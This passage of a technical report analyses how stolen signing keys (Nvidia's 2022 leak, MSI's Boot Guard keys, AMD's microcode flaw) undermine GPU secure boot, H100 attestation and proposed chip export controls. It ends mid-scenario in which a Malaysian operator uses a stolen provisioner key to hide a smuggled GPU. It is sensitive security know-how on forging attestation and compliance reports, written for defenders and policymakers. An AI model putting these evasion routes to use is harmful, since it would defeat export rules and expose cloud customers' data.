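The 2022 theft made this obstacle smaller. Lapsus$ claimed to have files on Falcon, the older family of control processors that carried out the start-up checks on Ampere GPUs. Such files would save a thief months of reverse engineering on Ampere and earlier chips. They would help less with the H100, whose three security processors use a different design, called RISC-V. However, Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022, a month after the theft, so design documents for it already existed and could have been among the stolen files. Nvidia can, at least in principle, replace a stolen key, but it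 cannot undo the leak of design information, so people who hold those files today could use them to exploit a firmware key stolen years later.

A forged image must also pass the chip's rollback protection, which does little to stop a thief who has the key. This protection prevents a chip from running firmware older than a set version, such as a release with a known flaw. The signature covers the version number, so an attacker without the key cannot relabel an old image as a newer one, but a thief with the key can sign a forged image with any version number the chip will accept. If a chip raises its minimum version whenever it runs newer firmware, a forged image with a very high number could also cause it to reject the vendor's later releases.

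It is unclear whether H100 systems block older firmware. According to Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, operators who use its confidential-computing features with version 1.8.0 or later of the firmware for its Hopper server boards cannot go back to 1.7.1 or earlier, because rollback "is not supported". That could mean that the hardware refuses the older version, or only that Nvidia won't help anyone who installs it. If the older version still runs, an attacker could exploit its flaws without stealing a key.

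### The 2023 MSI leak

PC makers have already lost firmware-signing keys. In 2023 the ransomware group Money Message stole data from MSI, which makes motherboards and laptops, and demanded $4 million. Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* reports that the group began publishing the files after MSI, by the group's account, decided not to pay. The firmware-security company Binarly searched the files for private keys. Its *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) lists firmware image-signing keys for 57 products and Intel Boot Guard keys for 166. Help Net Security and Duo's *Intel BootGuard Firmware Signing Keys Found in MSI Data Leak* both give 116 for Boot Guard. Both outlets were relaying Binarly's research, so Binarly's own figure is the better one to use.

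The firmware image keys let a computer recognise a genuine MSI update. Boot Guard does a different job, checking the computer's firmware every time it starts:

1. At manufacture, someone burns a hash of the manufacturer's root public key into fuses in the chipset, the chip that supports the main processor.
2. At start-up, Boot Guard compares that hash with the public key in a signed file called the key manifest.
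3. The key manifest contains the hash of another public key, which Boot Guard uses to check a file called the boot policy manifest.
4. The boot policy manifest contains the hash of the first block of firmware, which the computer compares with the block it is about to run.

The MSI files contained the private keys for both manifests. Anyone who downloaded the files could alter the firmware of an affected model and sign new manifests to match, and the altered firmware would pass Boot Guard's checks. Binarly concluded that the leak made the technology "completely ineffective" on those devices.

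Owners could get rid of the leaked key's hash only by replacing the hardware, because the hash was stored in fuses that cannot be reset. MSI could generate a new root key in minutes, but its hash would not match the one in machines already sold. Those machines would reject firmware that relied on the new key and go on accepting firmware that relied on the leaked one. MSI therefore had to keep using the leaked key for them, so its own updates and a thief's forgeries were equally valid. Binarly wrote that revoking such keys could take years or be "impossible by design", depending on the case. Some chips have room in their fuses for a replacement key, but the designer has to provide that room before the theft.

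The update keys were easier to deal with in theory, since a firmware update can tell a computer to trust a new key. But according to Slashdot's *Leak of MSI UEFI Signing Keys Stokes Fears of 'Doomsday' Supply Chain*, Binarly's founder, Alex Matrosov, pointed out that MSI lacked the automated patching that Dell and HP offer, and so had no comparable way to revoke keys. MSI told users to download firmware only from its official website. That protects them against fake updates, but not against an intruder who already has low-level access to a machine, which Duo describes as the precondition for installing a forged image and getting past Boot Guard.

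Binarly also examined the firmware images on MSI's website and concluded that the thieves had not planted malicious code in them. This is good evidence that MSI's official downloads were clean, but it doesn't rule out that someone later used the keys on individual machines, where most antivirus software could miss a forged image.

The damage may also extend well beyond MSI's products. Intel told ServeTheHome (*Intel Boot Guard OEM Private Key Allegedly Leaked*, 2023) that system manufacturers generate these Boot Guard keys and that they are not Intel signing keys. But Binarly found that Boot Guard keys leaked in 2022 from Lenovo's manufacturing partner LCFC were also used on Intel and Supermicro devices, and it suspected that Intel had been generating keys for its customers. Supermicro told ServeTheHome in May 2023 that, based on its review so far, its products were not affected, but in July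 Binarly still listed the company as affected.

Another key in the MSI files can sign tokens that give debugging access to a processor over USB. Binarly also found this key in ASUS source code and on devices from HP, Lenovo and three smaller companies. It may have been a development key that somebody forgot to replace. Binarly's *Dissecting Intel's Explanation of Key Usage in Integrated Firmware Images (IFWI)* mainly criticizes vendors for not validating the products they shipped to customers.

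Binarly's *Boot Guard cannot be trusted on multiple Clevo-based devices* (2025) reports that Clevo, a laptop manufacturer, had been distributing its private Boot Guard keys inside its firmware updates, exposing them without a theft. Some of the affected devices had received updates only a few months before Binarly checked them.

Like MSI, Nvidia could be unable to revoke a stolen key if the H100's boot ROM accepts only one key and the chip has no way to replace it. It is unclear from public descriptions of the H100 whether this is the case, so anyone responsible for many of these GPUs should ask Nvidia before a key is stolen.

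### AMD's microcode flaw

For years, an attacker could get AMD processors to accept forged microcode patches without the company's private key, which stayed secret. Microcode is the low-level code that determines how a processor carries out its instructions. AMD distributes corrections to it as patches, and a processor is supposed to accept only those that AMD has signed.

*AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), a post to a security mailing list, quotes the Google researchers' explanation of the flaw they found. The processor hashes the public key that comes with a patch and compares the result with a stored hash of AMD's key. It then hashes the patch to check the signature. AMD computed both hashes with CMAC, a function designed for a different purpose. Anyone who knows CMAC's secret key can construct two different inputs that give the same output.

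Every processor had to contain the secret key in order to do the check, so extracting it from one chip would compromise every chip that shared it. The researchers found the key on an old AMD Zen 1 processor and recognised it as the example key printed in a publication by NIST, the US standards agency. AMD kept using it until at least Zen 4. With that key, the researchers could make their own public key that matched AMD's stored hash, or write a new patch to fit a signature that AMD had made for an old one. They also had to work out the patch format themselves, and their success suggests that a lack of documentation slows a skilled team but doesn't stop it.

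AMD assigned the flaw the identifier CVE-2024-56161 and rated it 7.2 out of 10. An attacker needs administrator access to the server to exploit it, and can then load malicious microcode and break the protection of confidential virtual machines. The affected data-centre processors range from the EPYC 7001 series to the 9005 series, which AMD added to its list in April 2025. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025) covers a companion entry for the same weakness, which also has consequences for ordinary programs. Malicious microcode could change how instructions execute and expose the operating system's data.

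Gu and colleagues studied the H100 in a server with EPYC 9634 processors, which belong to the 9004 series on AMD's list. The customer's virtual machine holds the data before it goes to the GPU and the keys that encrypt it on the way. An attacker who broke into the virtual machine with forged microcode could take both, even if Nvidia's firmware keys were safe and the GPU was working as intended.

Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, and AMD sent a fix to its customers in confidence on 17 December. In January 2025 ASUS mentioned the flaw in the notes for a motherboard update. Google's Tavis Ormandy noticed the mention, which disappeared within a day or so. AMD and Google announced the flaw on 3 February. Google held back the full details until 5 March to give operators time to restore trust in their confidential workloads.

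AMD's fix replaced CMAC in the checking routine with a secure hash function. To prevent anyone from loading a forged patch before the new routine was in place, AMD also updated the firmware of its Secure Processor, a separate security processor inside the chip, to install the routine before the main cores can load any microcode. On servers with the update, a customer's virtual machine can check through attestation that the fix is active.

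This worked because AMD still had sole control of its private key and could use a processor that runs earlier to change the faulty check. MSI had neither advantage. Boot Guard's check was sound, but the fuses made it trust a key that had been stolen.

AMD's repair has still been slow to reach some machines. According to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), a complete fix requires a start-up firmware update from the server's manufacturer, and an operating-system update cannot supply it. Without it, a machine cannot verify AMD's new signature format, so it cannot load newer microcode. Linux instead loads the last compatible patches, from October 2025, so these machines also miss any later microcode fixes.

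### Which claims about firmware survive a theft

A responder usually has to decide quickly which claims about a GPU's firmware to keep trusting. The table assumes that Nvidia signs drivers and firmware with separate keys, as the account of the 2022 theft suggests.

| Claim about a GPU | Only the driver key is lost | The firmware key is lost |
|---|---|---|
| The permanent boot code is what Nvidia built in | Survives | Survives |
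| Firmware that passed secure boot came from Nvidia | Survives | Fails for every image that the key can sign |
| A firmware file is genuine because it matches a copy saved before the theft | Survives | Survives, because the comparison does not use the signature |
| The GPU is running the latest firmware | Doubtful if the only evidence comes from the driver | Doubtful, because a forged image can carry any version number |
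| The GPU's security settings are as the driver reports them | Doubtful on any machine that may have run a forged driver | Doubtful |

A thief with only a driver key could still use a malicious driver to misreport the firmware version, try to change the GPU's settings, or supply an older genuine firmware image if the chip's rollback rules allow it. The operator can deal with all of these by removing the driver, restoring the settings and rechecking the firmware from a clean system.

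A stolen firmware key does more damage the earlier the firmware it signs runs in the start-up sequence. If the key signs only the GSP's images, the operator can still trust the FSP's firmware, but not the GSP or anything it starts. If the key signs the FSP's firmware, everything after the boot ROM is in doubt, unless a separate key protects the external chip's check. If Nvidia uses one key for several stages, the responder has to assume the worst of these cases. Attestation may still reveal a forged image, unless the forged code can interfere with the measurements or the key that signs them.

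## What a stolen identity key does to attestation

A thief who can forge firmware can get a GPU to run it, but a customer can still ask the GPU for a signed report of what it is running. The customer's verifier checks that report against two chains of certificates. The device chain shows that a genuine Nvidia chip signed the report, and the reference-value chain shows that Nvidia approved the firmware the report describes. The two chains use different keys, so a theft will often compromise only one of them.

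### How a verifier checks an H100

A customer who rents an H100 for confidential work runs their software in a virtual machine whose memory the server's main processor encrypts, so the server's operator cannot read it. The verifier can also run in this virtual machine. Gu and colleagues intercepted the verifier's exchange with their own H100 and found that it relies on five certificates.

| Certificate | Key that it certifies | Key that signed it | Where the verifier gets it |
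|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Nvidia's device root key | The root key itself | Its own copy, in place of the driver's |
| Model | An intermediate key, apparently for one type of chip | Root key | The driver |
| Provisioner | The key that certifies individual chips | Model key | The driver |
| Device identity | The key that the factory burned into this chip | Provisioner key | The GPU |
| Attestation | The key that signs this chip's reports | Device identity key | The GPU |

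Because the verifier has its own copy of the root, it can safely take the model and provisioner certificates even from a malicious driver. Nobody can forge a model certificate that verifies against the real root without the root's private key. The driver could withhold the certificates, but then attestation would fail and the customer would send no data.

The verifier checks the signatures from the device identity certificate up to the root and asks an Nvidia server whether each certificate is still good. It requests the report only after these checks.

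The lowest two certificates come from the GPU because they concern keys that should exist only inside it. The GPU derives its attestation key partly from measurements of certain firmware, so changing that firmware produces a different key, and the device identity key signs a certificate for the new key.

The verifier also checks that a firmware identifier in the certificates matches the report. Nvidia doesn't explain in its list of GPU checks what the identifier contains, but NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a similar scheme for the ConnectX-8, a network chip. The ConnectX-8 generates two new certificates at each start-up. One holds a hash of the hardware configuration and the first firmware that can be changed, and the other holds a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards.

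The H100's report contains 64 measurement records and the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the start-up firmware stored on the GPU's board. The verifier uses the versions to download two files of reference values from Nvidia, one for each. It completes each file's certificate chain with its own copy of the reference-value root and checks the file's signature. It then combines the approved values into one list and compares the records with it. If any record fails to match, the verifier treats the GPU as not being in the expected state. If every record matches, the customer can switch the GPU to its ready state and start work.

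The attestation report contains the versions to look up, so a match shows that the GPU runs firmware Nvidia approved at some point, but not that the firmware is recent. A customer can exclude old releases with known flaws by comparing the version numbers in the result with their own minimum.

### What each stolen key can forge

When someone steals a key that signs certificates, the private keys below it usually remain secret, so the thief has to issue at least one new certificate. A verifier could detect the new certificate by checking it against a list of all the genuine certificates at that level. Nvidia's list of checks includes no such comparison, and the standard verifier accepts any certificate that chains to the root and has a good status. How easily anyone could notice a forgery therefore depends heavily on the records Nvidia and its customers keep.

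A thief with a chip's attestation key can sign reports in that chip's name with any measurements they choose. A firmware update may make the chip derive a new attestation key, but the old key's certificate remains valid. Intel (2026) publishes a sample result in which the device certificate chain expires on 31 December 9999, so Nvidia can't count on certificates expiring. The device identity key is more useful to a thief, who could use it to certify new attestation keys for whatever firmware they wanted to claim.

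The theft casts doubt on only one chip, but any number of servers, including servers with no GPU, could present reports that appear to come from it at the same time. Each verification result includes a unique device identifier, so someone who saw results from many customers might notice the same GPU in two data centres, though a single customer would see nothing odd. Nvidia is in the best position to look for duplicates, even when customers run the verifier themselves. Intel's optional local verifier, for instance, replaces the call to Nvidia's verification service but still gets reference values and certificate statuses from Nvidia.

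A thief with a provisioner key doesn't need a chip. They can generate a device identity key on an ordinary computer, certify it with the stolen key, use it to certify an attestation key, and sign reports for a GPU that does not exist. They can do this for as many invented GPUs as they like. The real GPUs that Nvidia certified with the same key still produce accurate reports, but a verifier can't tell them apart from the invented ones. Nvidia would have to issue new certificates for the real GPUs, whose own keys are still secret.

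Nvidia's documents don't specify how many GPUs depend on each provisioner key. For its switch units, Nvidia keeps the product-level key at its headquarters, and each factory has several keys of its own. If Nvidia does the same for GPUs, stealing one factory key would affect part of that factory's output. Factory keys are also probably easier to steal than the product-level key, because they have to be available on a production line.

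If Nvidia has kept a record of every device certificate it issued, its certificate-status server could expose a forged certificate for a GPU that Nvidia never made by replying "unknown". Nvidia does not specify in its list of checks whether the server replies "unknown" for any certificate missing from its records, or only withholds "good" from certificates that someone has revoked. Status requests normally identify a certificate by its issuer and serial number, so the check would also miss a forgery that reused the serial number of a real chip's certificate. Comparing a hash of the whole certificate would avoid this problem.

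As a further safeguard, the switch units' security chips hold an endorsement key, certified by the chip's manufacturer, to prove ownership of a real security chip. A thief with only Nvidia's factory key could not forge the manufacturer's certificate, so if a verifier also checked the endorsement key, the thief would need a genuine security chip for each false device. The GPU's five certificates all lead back to Nvidia, and Gu and colleagues describe no second chain from another company.

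A thief with the model key could create new provisioners. A thief with the root key could create new models, and so forge reports describing any kind of device whose verifiers rely on that root. Verifiers keep their own copies of the root certificate, so they would continue to accept the thief's certificates until someone replaced those copies.

A thief who stole only the root key would still lack the private keys of Nvidia's existing models and provisioners, and would have to create new ones. A customer who had saved the genuine intermediate certificates before the theft could therefore detect and reject any others, and go on checking existing GPUs. For one of its switch units, Nvidia publishes fingerprints of the product certificate and the four issuing certificates, which anyone could use to build a list of genuine certificates. The list would need updating whenever Nvidia opened a new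 production line, and during an incident the customer would need a way other than the root key's signature to confirm that a new certificate was genuine.

Some Nvidia devices can be attested only through the company's own root. The external security chips in its switch units, which it calls external roots of trust, all come with certificates under an Nvidia root, and Nvidia states that they do not support attestation certificates from anyone else. After a theft, an operator couldn't install their own certificate to check one of these chips independently. On the ConnectX-8 network chip, however, Nvidia keeps its own certificate chain in one slot and lets customers load theirs into others. A customer who had done this before a theft could still recognise their own chips, as long as the chips' private keys were safe.

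A thief with the reference-value key can approve any hash but can't put new firmware on a chip. On its own, the key is probably most useful for making old firmware acceptable again. Suppose Nvidia has withdrawn the reference values for a release with a serious flaw. The release still has a valid firmware signature, so if the chip's rollback rules allow it, a dishonest operator could install it and use a forged reference-value file to get it approved.

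The thief would also have to get the false file to the verifier, which normally downloads it from Nvidia's service, by breaking into the service or tampering with the download. A false file could also leave out the correct hashes, which would make genuine GPUs fail attestation. Either kind of forgery could affect every GPU whose firmware the file describes. Customers could detect it by comparing the file with a saved copy or with the files other customers received for the same version.

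Expiry dates limit this theft more than they limit a theft from the device chain. In Intel's June 2026 sample, the certificates for the VBIOS and driver reference files expire in October and December 2027. A thief with only the keys for those certificates could not use them for long after that, because Nvidia's verifier reports whether a certificate has expired.

A thief with the signing key of Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service can forge a favourable result for any GPU, real or invented, without a report from the GPU. Intruders similarly used a stolen Microsoft key to forge login tokens in 2023. A thief who answers the customer's request can also include the right nonce, because the customer sends it with the request.

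If the rented server fetches the attestation result and passes it on to the customer, a dishonest operator can substitute a forgery. If the customer's own software asks Nvidia's service directly over a secure connection, the operator also has to interfere with that connection. Intel's service also sends its own request directly to Nvidia.

Customers who recheck the chips' original reports would detect a false result. Nvidia could search for many false results at once by comparing the results in circulation with its log of the results it issued.

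### Forged firmware on a genuine chip

The firmware key belongs to neither certificate chain, but if someone steals it, attestation is the customer's main protection. Suppose a dishonest cloud operator has only a stolen Nvidia firmware key. The operator alters the main program of the GSP, the processor that manages the GPU, so that it leaks the secret that protects the customer's data. The operator then signs the altered program and starts the GPU. Secure boot accepts the program because its signature is valid.

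The customer's verifier then asks the GPU for a report and gets these results:

| Check | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate chain of the device | Passes | The chip is genuine and Nvidia certified it |
| Firmware identifier matches the report | Passes | Both come from the same start-up |
| Signature on the report | Passes | The chip signed it with its own attestation key |
| Nonce | Passes | The report is new |
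| Secure boot on, debugging off | Passes | The operator did not need to change either |
| Signatures on the reference-value files | Passes | Nvidia signed them |
| Measurements match the reference values | Fails | Nvidia never approved the altered program's hash |

Only the last check catches the forgery. The chip is genuine and accurately reports its firmware, but Nvidia never released that firmware, so attestation fails. The customer's software must then refuse to send data, because nothing in the GPU stops the altered program from running. A customer who doesn't request attestation has no protection. Nvidia says that measured and attested start-up arrived with Hopper, the H100's generation, so older GPUs may check a forged image only for a valid signature, which it has.

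The comparison detects an altered program because genuine code that runs earlier hashes the program before it starts. If the operator forges that earlier code instead, the forged code could record the genuine program's hash while running a different program. All 64 records might then match the reference values.

The way the GPU derives its attestation key is probably meant to prevent this. If permanent code hashes the first changeable firmware and derives the attestation key from the result, forged firmware will receive a different key than genuine firmware would. The device identity key would then sign a certificate containing the new key and an accurate identifier of the forged firmware. The forged firmware could not later change that certificate unless it could access the device identity key.

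This protects a customer only if the verifier compares the identifier with the value that approved firmware produces. Nvidia describes the check as a comparison between the certificate and the report, which forged code could pass by reporting its own identifier accurately and falsifying everything else. One of the 64 records might cover the comparison with approved firmware, but public descriptions of the H100 don't specify which component each record measures, or which code measures it. Anyone responsible for many of these GPUs should ask Nvidia both questions, because the answers determine whether attestation still works after a key for early firmware is stolen.

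It also matters whether forged firmware can use the device identity key, and the evidence is mixed. Gu and colleagues infer from Nvidia's patents that only SEC2, the GPU's security processor, can reach the key, but they also found that the device identity certificate corresponds to permanent start-up code in the GSP. If permanent code uses the key and then locks it away, firmware loaded later can't misuse it. If SEC2's changeable firmware can use the key, someone with SEC2's firmware key could obtain false certificates from any GPU that ran the forged firmware, which would amount to stealing the identity keys of many chips.

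On boards with the external security chip, an operator can also ask that chip for its own report on the flash memory that holds the first processor's firmware. A forged image stored there would have the wrong hash, even if the GPU's report looked correct. This check would help an honest operator whose server an intruder had altered, but it would help a customer much less if the operator were dishonest, because the operator controls the management channel that carries the chip's report.

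The measurement comparison fails if the thief has the reference-value key as well and can deliver a false reference file. That combination is plausible if one intrusion reaches a system that signs both firmware and reference files. A responder who confirms that a firmware key was stolen should therefore check immediately whether the same system or staff accounts could sign reference values.

### Which checks survive

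The table below summarizes the cases, assuming that the thief has only the key in the left-hand column. "Accurate measurements" means that the hashes in a report describe the firmware actually running.

| Lost key | Genuine chip | Accurate measurements | Genuine reference values | What could reveal a forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip's attestation or device identity key | Fails for that chip's identity | Fails for that chip's identity | Survives | The same device identifier in two places |
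| Provisioner key | Fails for every chip under that key | Fails for every chip under that key | Survives | A list of the device certificates that Nvidia issued |
| Model or root key | Fails for devices below it, unless the verifier has a list of known intermediates | Same | Survives | A certificate that is missing from that list |
| Reference-value key | Survives | Survives | Fails for the products that the key covers | A reference file saved before the theft |
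| Verification service's key | Survives if the customer checks the report itself | Same | Survives | The original report, or the service's log |
| Key for late-stage firmware | Survives | Survives | Survives | The measurement comparison |
| Key for early firmware | Survives unless the forged code can use the device identity key | Doubtful | Survives | The firmware identifier, if the verifier knows the right value; on some boards, the external chip |

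A stolen device key does not help the thief change a GPU's firmware, or a stolen firmware key help them pass off a nonexistent GPU as real. A responder who knows that only one kind of key was stolen can usually keep relying on the checks in the other columns.

### Keys taken from single machines

A thief inside Nvidia's network would probably not find the per-chip keys there, but someone with physical access to a machine may be able to get them. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) showed that a hobbyist with physical access to a recent server could extract secrets from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. The equipment cost less than $1,000, and much of it was second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost of a comparable setup at about $170,000.

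The researchers obtained the key that certifies the processor's attestation keys from one fully patched Intel server. This key plays much the same role as the device identity key in an H100. Intel's attestation system rated the server "UpToDate", its fully trusted status. With the key, the researchers could certify their own attestation keys and sign reports for software that had no protection. According to The Hacker News (2025), they said they could read a customer's data and return incorrect output "while still faking a successfully completed attestation process".

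The theft exposed one processor's key and no others, so a customer who accepted reports only from a specific, different machine would have been safe. But many services accept a report from any genuine Intel processor, whoever owns it. A thief with one extracted key can pose to these services as any number of trustworthy servers.

The researchers also got past Nvidia's attestation without extracting an Nvidia key, by presenting a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. In two applications, a host for programming notebooks and an interface to a language model, they ran the work outside any protected environment while the Nvidia checks still passed. Both applications relied on dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala Network for running software in protected virtual machines.

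The borrowed report came from a real GPU with a valid certificate chain, and nothing in Nvidia's list of checks shows which server the GPU is in. A nonce shows only that the report is new. Normally, the customer knows that the GPU and the virtual machine belong together because software in the virtual machine sets up an encrypted connection with the GPU, and the customer can verify that software through the main processor's report. Once the researchers could forge the processor's report, the customer had no reliable evidence linking the GPU to the work. Intel's documentation says that trust in the GPU depends on the processor's protected environment and that attesting the GPU alone is not a complete solution.

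A valid GPU report from a fraudulent server therefore doesn't prove that Nvidia's keys have leaked. If the operator has recorded which GPUs are in which servers, the device identifier can help show whether the report was borrowed, because it will belong to a GPU from somewhere else.

*TEE.fail* also reports two other cases of key extraction. The researchers extracted a private key from one node of Secret, a blockchain network that runs confidential programs, and used it to obtain the master key shared by all the network's validators, which exposed the whole network. On AMD's Zen 5 server processors, they recovered signing keys from encryption software running inside a confidential virtual machine, even with AMD's newest protection against this type of attack turned on. Those keys belonged to the software, so the result doesn't show that AMD's own attestation keys leaked.

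Both manufacturers said their products do not promise to prevent physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company does not plan to provide mitigations. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's earlier position. The Hacker News reported that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack outside the laboratory.

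The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a customer who rents from a large cloud company and trusts it to keep strangers away from its servers. It is much less reassuring for a service that lets anonymous operators join with their own hardware, as several blockchain networks do, because the customer hoped not to have to trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues report that some of these services have begun to check that a machine is in a known data centre, or to accept only processors on a list. Either measure would also help against a stolen provisioner key, because invented devices would not be on the list.

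The attack matters even if nobody repeats it on an Nvidia GPU, because the borrowed report was enough. Attacking the GPU directly would probably be harder, because the H100's memory sits inside the same package as the processor. Gu and colleagues note that opening the package carries a high risk of destroying the chip. Nvidia's security model also excludes such attacks.

An extracted key is also harder to respond to than a leaked file. The Intel server in the study kept its trusted status after the researchers had its key, so a verifier had no reason to reject its reports. Intel told the researchers that an update could not change the memory encryption of existing processors, and the researchers expect similar attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. A service that has accepted machines from unknown operators may therefore never learn whether someone has extracted a key, or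 which machine it came from. It can limit the damage by not storing secrets that unlock the whole service on any single machine.

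## What key theft does to rules enforced through AI chips

The victims of the thefts described so far, such as people whose PCs loaded malware signed with Nvidia's stolen keys, wanted their machines to reject forged signatures. A cloud customer likewise wants a forged attestation report to fail. Lawmakers and researchers now propose using the same kind of signature to enforce rules against the chips' owners, such as US limits on sending advanced AI chips to China. An owner who wants to break such a rule benefits if checks accept a forged signature.

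Dishonest owners are harder to deal with than intruders. They have the hardware in their own building, run the servers and network that carry its reports, and can refuse any update that would stop the forgery from working. They also won't upload their forgeries to a malware-scanning site, where researchers found the 2022 forgeries. A forged compliance report goes only to the verifier it is meant to deceive, so a lack of known forgeries would be weak evidence that a compliance key was still safe.

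Smugglers also have enough money to buy a stolen key. US prosecutors accuse China-linked rings of trying to move more than $160 million worth of Nvidia processors, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

### The key behind each rule

The main proposals, which rely on different keys, are to verify a chip's location, report how its owner uses it, make it stop working without a current licence, and let someone switch it off remotely.

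A server at a known place (a landmark) checks a chip's location by sending it a random challenge, and the chip signs its reply with its attestation key. TRT World reports that Nvidia's method estimates a chip's position from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge was sent must come from within about 1,000 km. The chip's owner can delay a reply but can't speed it up.

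Suppose an owner moves a chip from Johor, Malaysia, to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, and forwards the challenges there. Each reply to a landmark near Johor would take at least 26 milliseconds longer, a delay the landmark would detect. But if the owner has a copy of the chip's attestation key, an ordinary computer in Johor can sign the replies with no extra delay. Because the timing shows where the key is, it locates the chip only if the key has never left it.

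Usage reporting would let a chip's owner prove, for example, how much computing a training run used. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes how a protected part of the chip could verify this without the owner revealing sensitive data. The attestation key shows that a usage report came from a real chip, but the count is accurate only if the firmware that does the counting is genuine. Someone with the firmware key could sign altered firmware that makes a real chip undercount.

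CNAS also proposes operating licences that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. The chip checks each licence with a stored public key, so the scheme relies on the matching private key staying secret. If updatable firmware does the checking, the firmware key must stay secret too. A remote off-switch relies on a command key, which signs the order to stop.

| Rule | Keys it relies on | What a dishonest owner could do with a stolen key | What a thief could do to other owners |
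|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Attestation key, or a key that can certify one | Answer from the approved site for a chip that has left | Make their chips appear to be in a banned country |
| Usage reporting | Attestation key; firmware key | Report less computing than the chip did | Report forbidden use in their name |
| Operating licence | Licence key; sometimes firmware key | Run chips indefinitely without permission | Little directly, though replacing the key may interrupt their chips |
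| Remote off-switch | Command key | Little, unless the same key can switch chips back on | Disable every chip that accepts the key |

### False reports and forged commands

The last two columns describe different harms. A false compliance report undermines the rule without harming honest owners, so nobody has a reason to complain and the false reporting can continue for years. A forged shutdown command harms its victims at once, and they notice immediately.

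Victims of a forged command, like victims of malware, will install a fix as soon as the vendor has one, because they want their chips to reject the stolen key. But they may be unable to install it if their chips no longer run. The attacker would also need a way to deliver the command, so a data centre would be safer if it kept its management network off the internet.

Licences that expire avoid some of this danger. A chip stops when its licence expires, without needing a command, so a thief with the licence key can keep chips running but can't stop them. An attacker who wanted to stop them would have to prevent the issuer from renewing licences, perhaps by taking its service offline. Longer licences make it easier for honest owners to keep running through such an attack, but they also give smuggled chips more time to run.

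Somebody could use false reports to frame an honest competitor. A thief with a provisioner key, which a factory uses to certify individual chips, could issue a second certificate in the name of a competitor's chip and use it in a banned country to answer a location check. After a theft, an investigator would need to see the suspect chip before concluding that its owner had moved it.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's location software

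The US Chip Security Act would make some of these checks compulsory. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December 2026 to include it in the annual defence bill. His was the last approval the act needed from congressional leaders. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law, but it had not done so by 4 December.

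The final text was not yet public then, though Eastland's sources said that the bill had changed little. The most recent full version is the one that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June. It would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad, so that someone could verify whether their owners had diverted them. Any of these would count:

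- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements by a US company, or another company that the department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- timed replies to a trusted landmark server;
- another method that the department finds convincing.

The bill's "attestations" are company statements made by people, and no chip has to sign them. The amendment does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a mechanism that confines a chip to one area, or physical changes to hardware. It also exempts chips inside the United States.

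Huizenga's text has no specific provision for the theft of signing keys, but under it the final rule "may include" a duty to tell the government when a mechanism fails to confirm a chip's status, including after attempts to spoof it. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March version, in which the rule "includes" that duty. The original U.S. House version of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required anyone licensed or otherwise authorised to export the chips to report credible information about tampering. All three versions depend on somebody noticing the problem, which a good forgery would prevent.

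Huizenga also asks the department to estimate what it would cost to defeat these mechanisms at scale. That estimate should include key theft. Someone who attacks the hardware has to work on each chip and may damage equipment, while someone with a stolen provisioner key can forge identities for a thousand nonexistent chips at almost the same cost as for one.

Meanwhile, Tom's Hardware reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed its own tracking software, which relies on network delays. Nvidia described it as a tool that customers could install to monitor their equipment. In May 2026, the company announced that the service, now called Fleet Intelligence, was generally available (NVIDIA, 2026). According to people familiar with the programme cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud providers in the region had to enrol if they wanted official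 partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require enrolment from all non-US neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI computing.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He said they had never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it.

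TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia also plans to inspect chips at customers' sites but has announced no penalties. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia has given no timetable and has not explained how it will check location during government audits.

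The enforcement method greatly affects how much a stolen key would matter. According to Nvidia, an open-source program on each server collects data, and the GPU signs a report of its measurements. Daily or on demand, the program sends the report to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which tells Fleet Intelligence whether it passed. This check establishes that a genuine chip is running approved firmware, but the measurements don't show where the chip is.

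The attestation also works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older Hopper chips, including the H100, but it gets no signed report from them. Even without a stolen key, an owner who controls the server could probably alter the program to report H100s as present after they had left the building.

### One false chip in a regulator's count

On a Blackwell GPU the owner does need a key. Suppose that a data-centre company in Malaysia has bought a stolen provisioner key, removed one GPU and sold it to a buyer in China. The company still has to account for it, and could do so like this:

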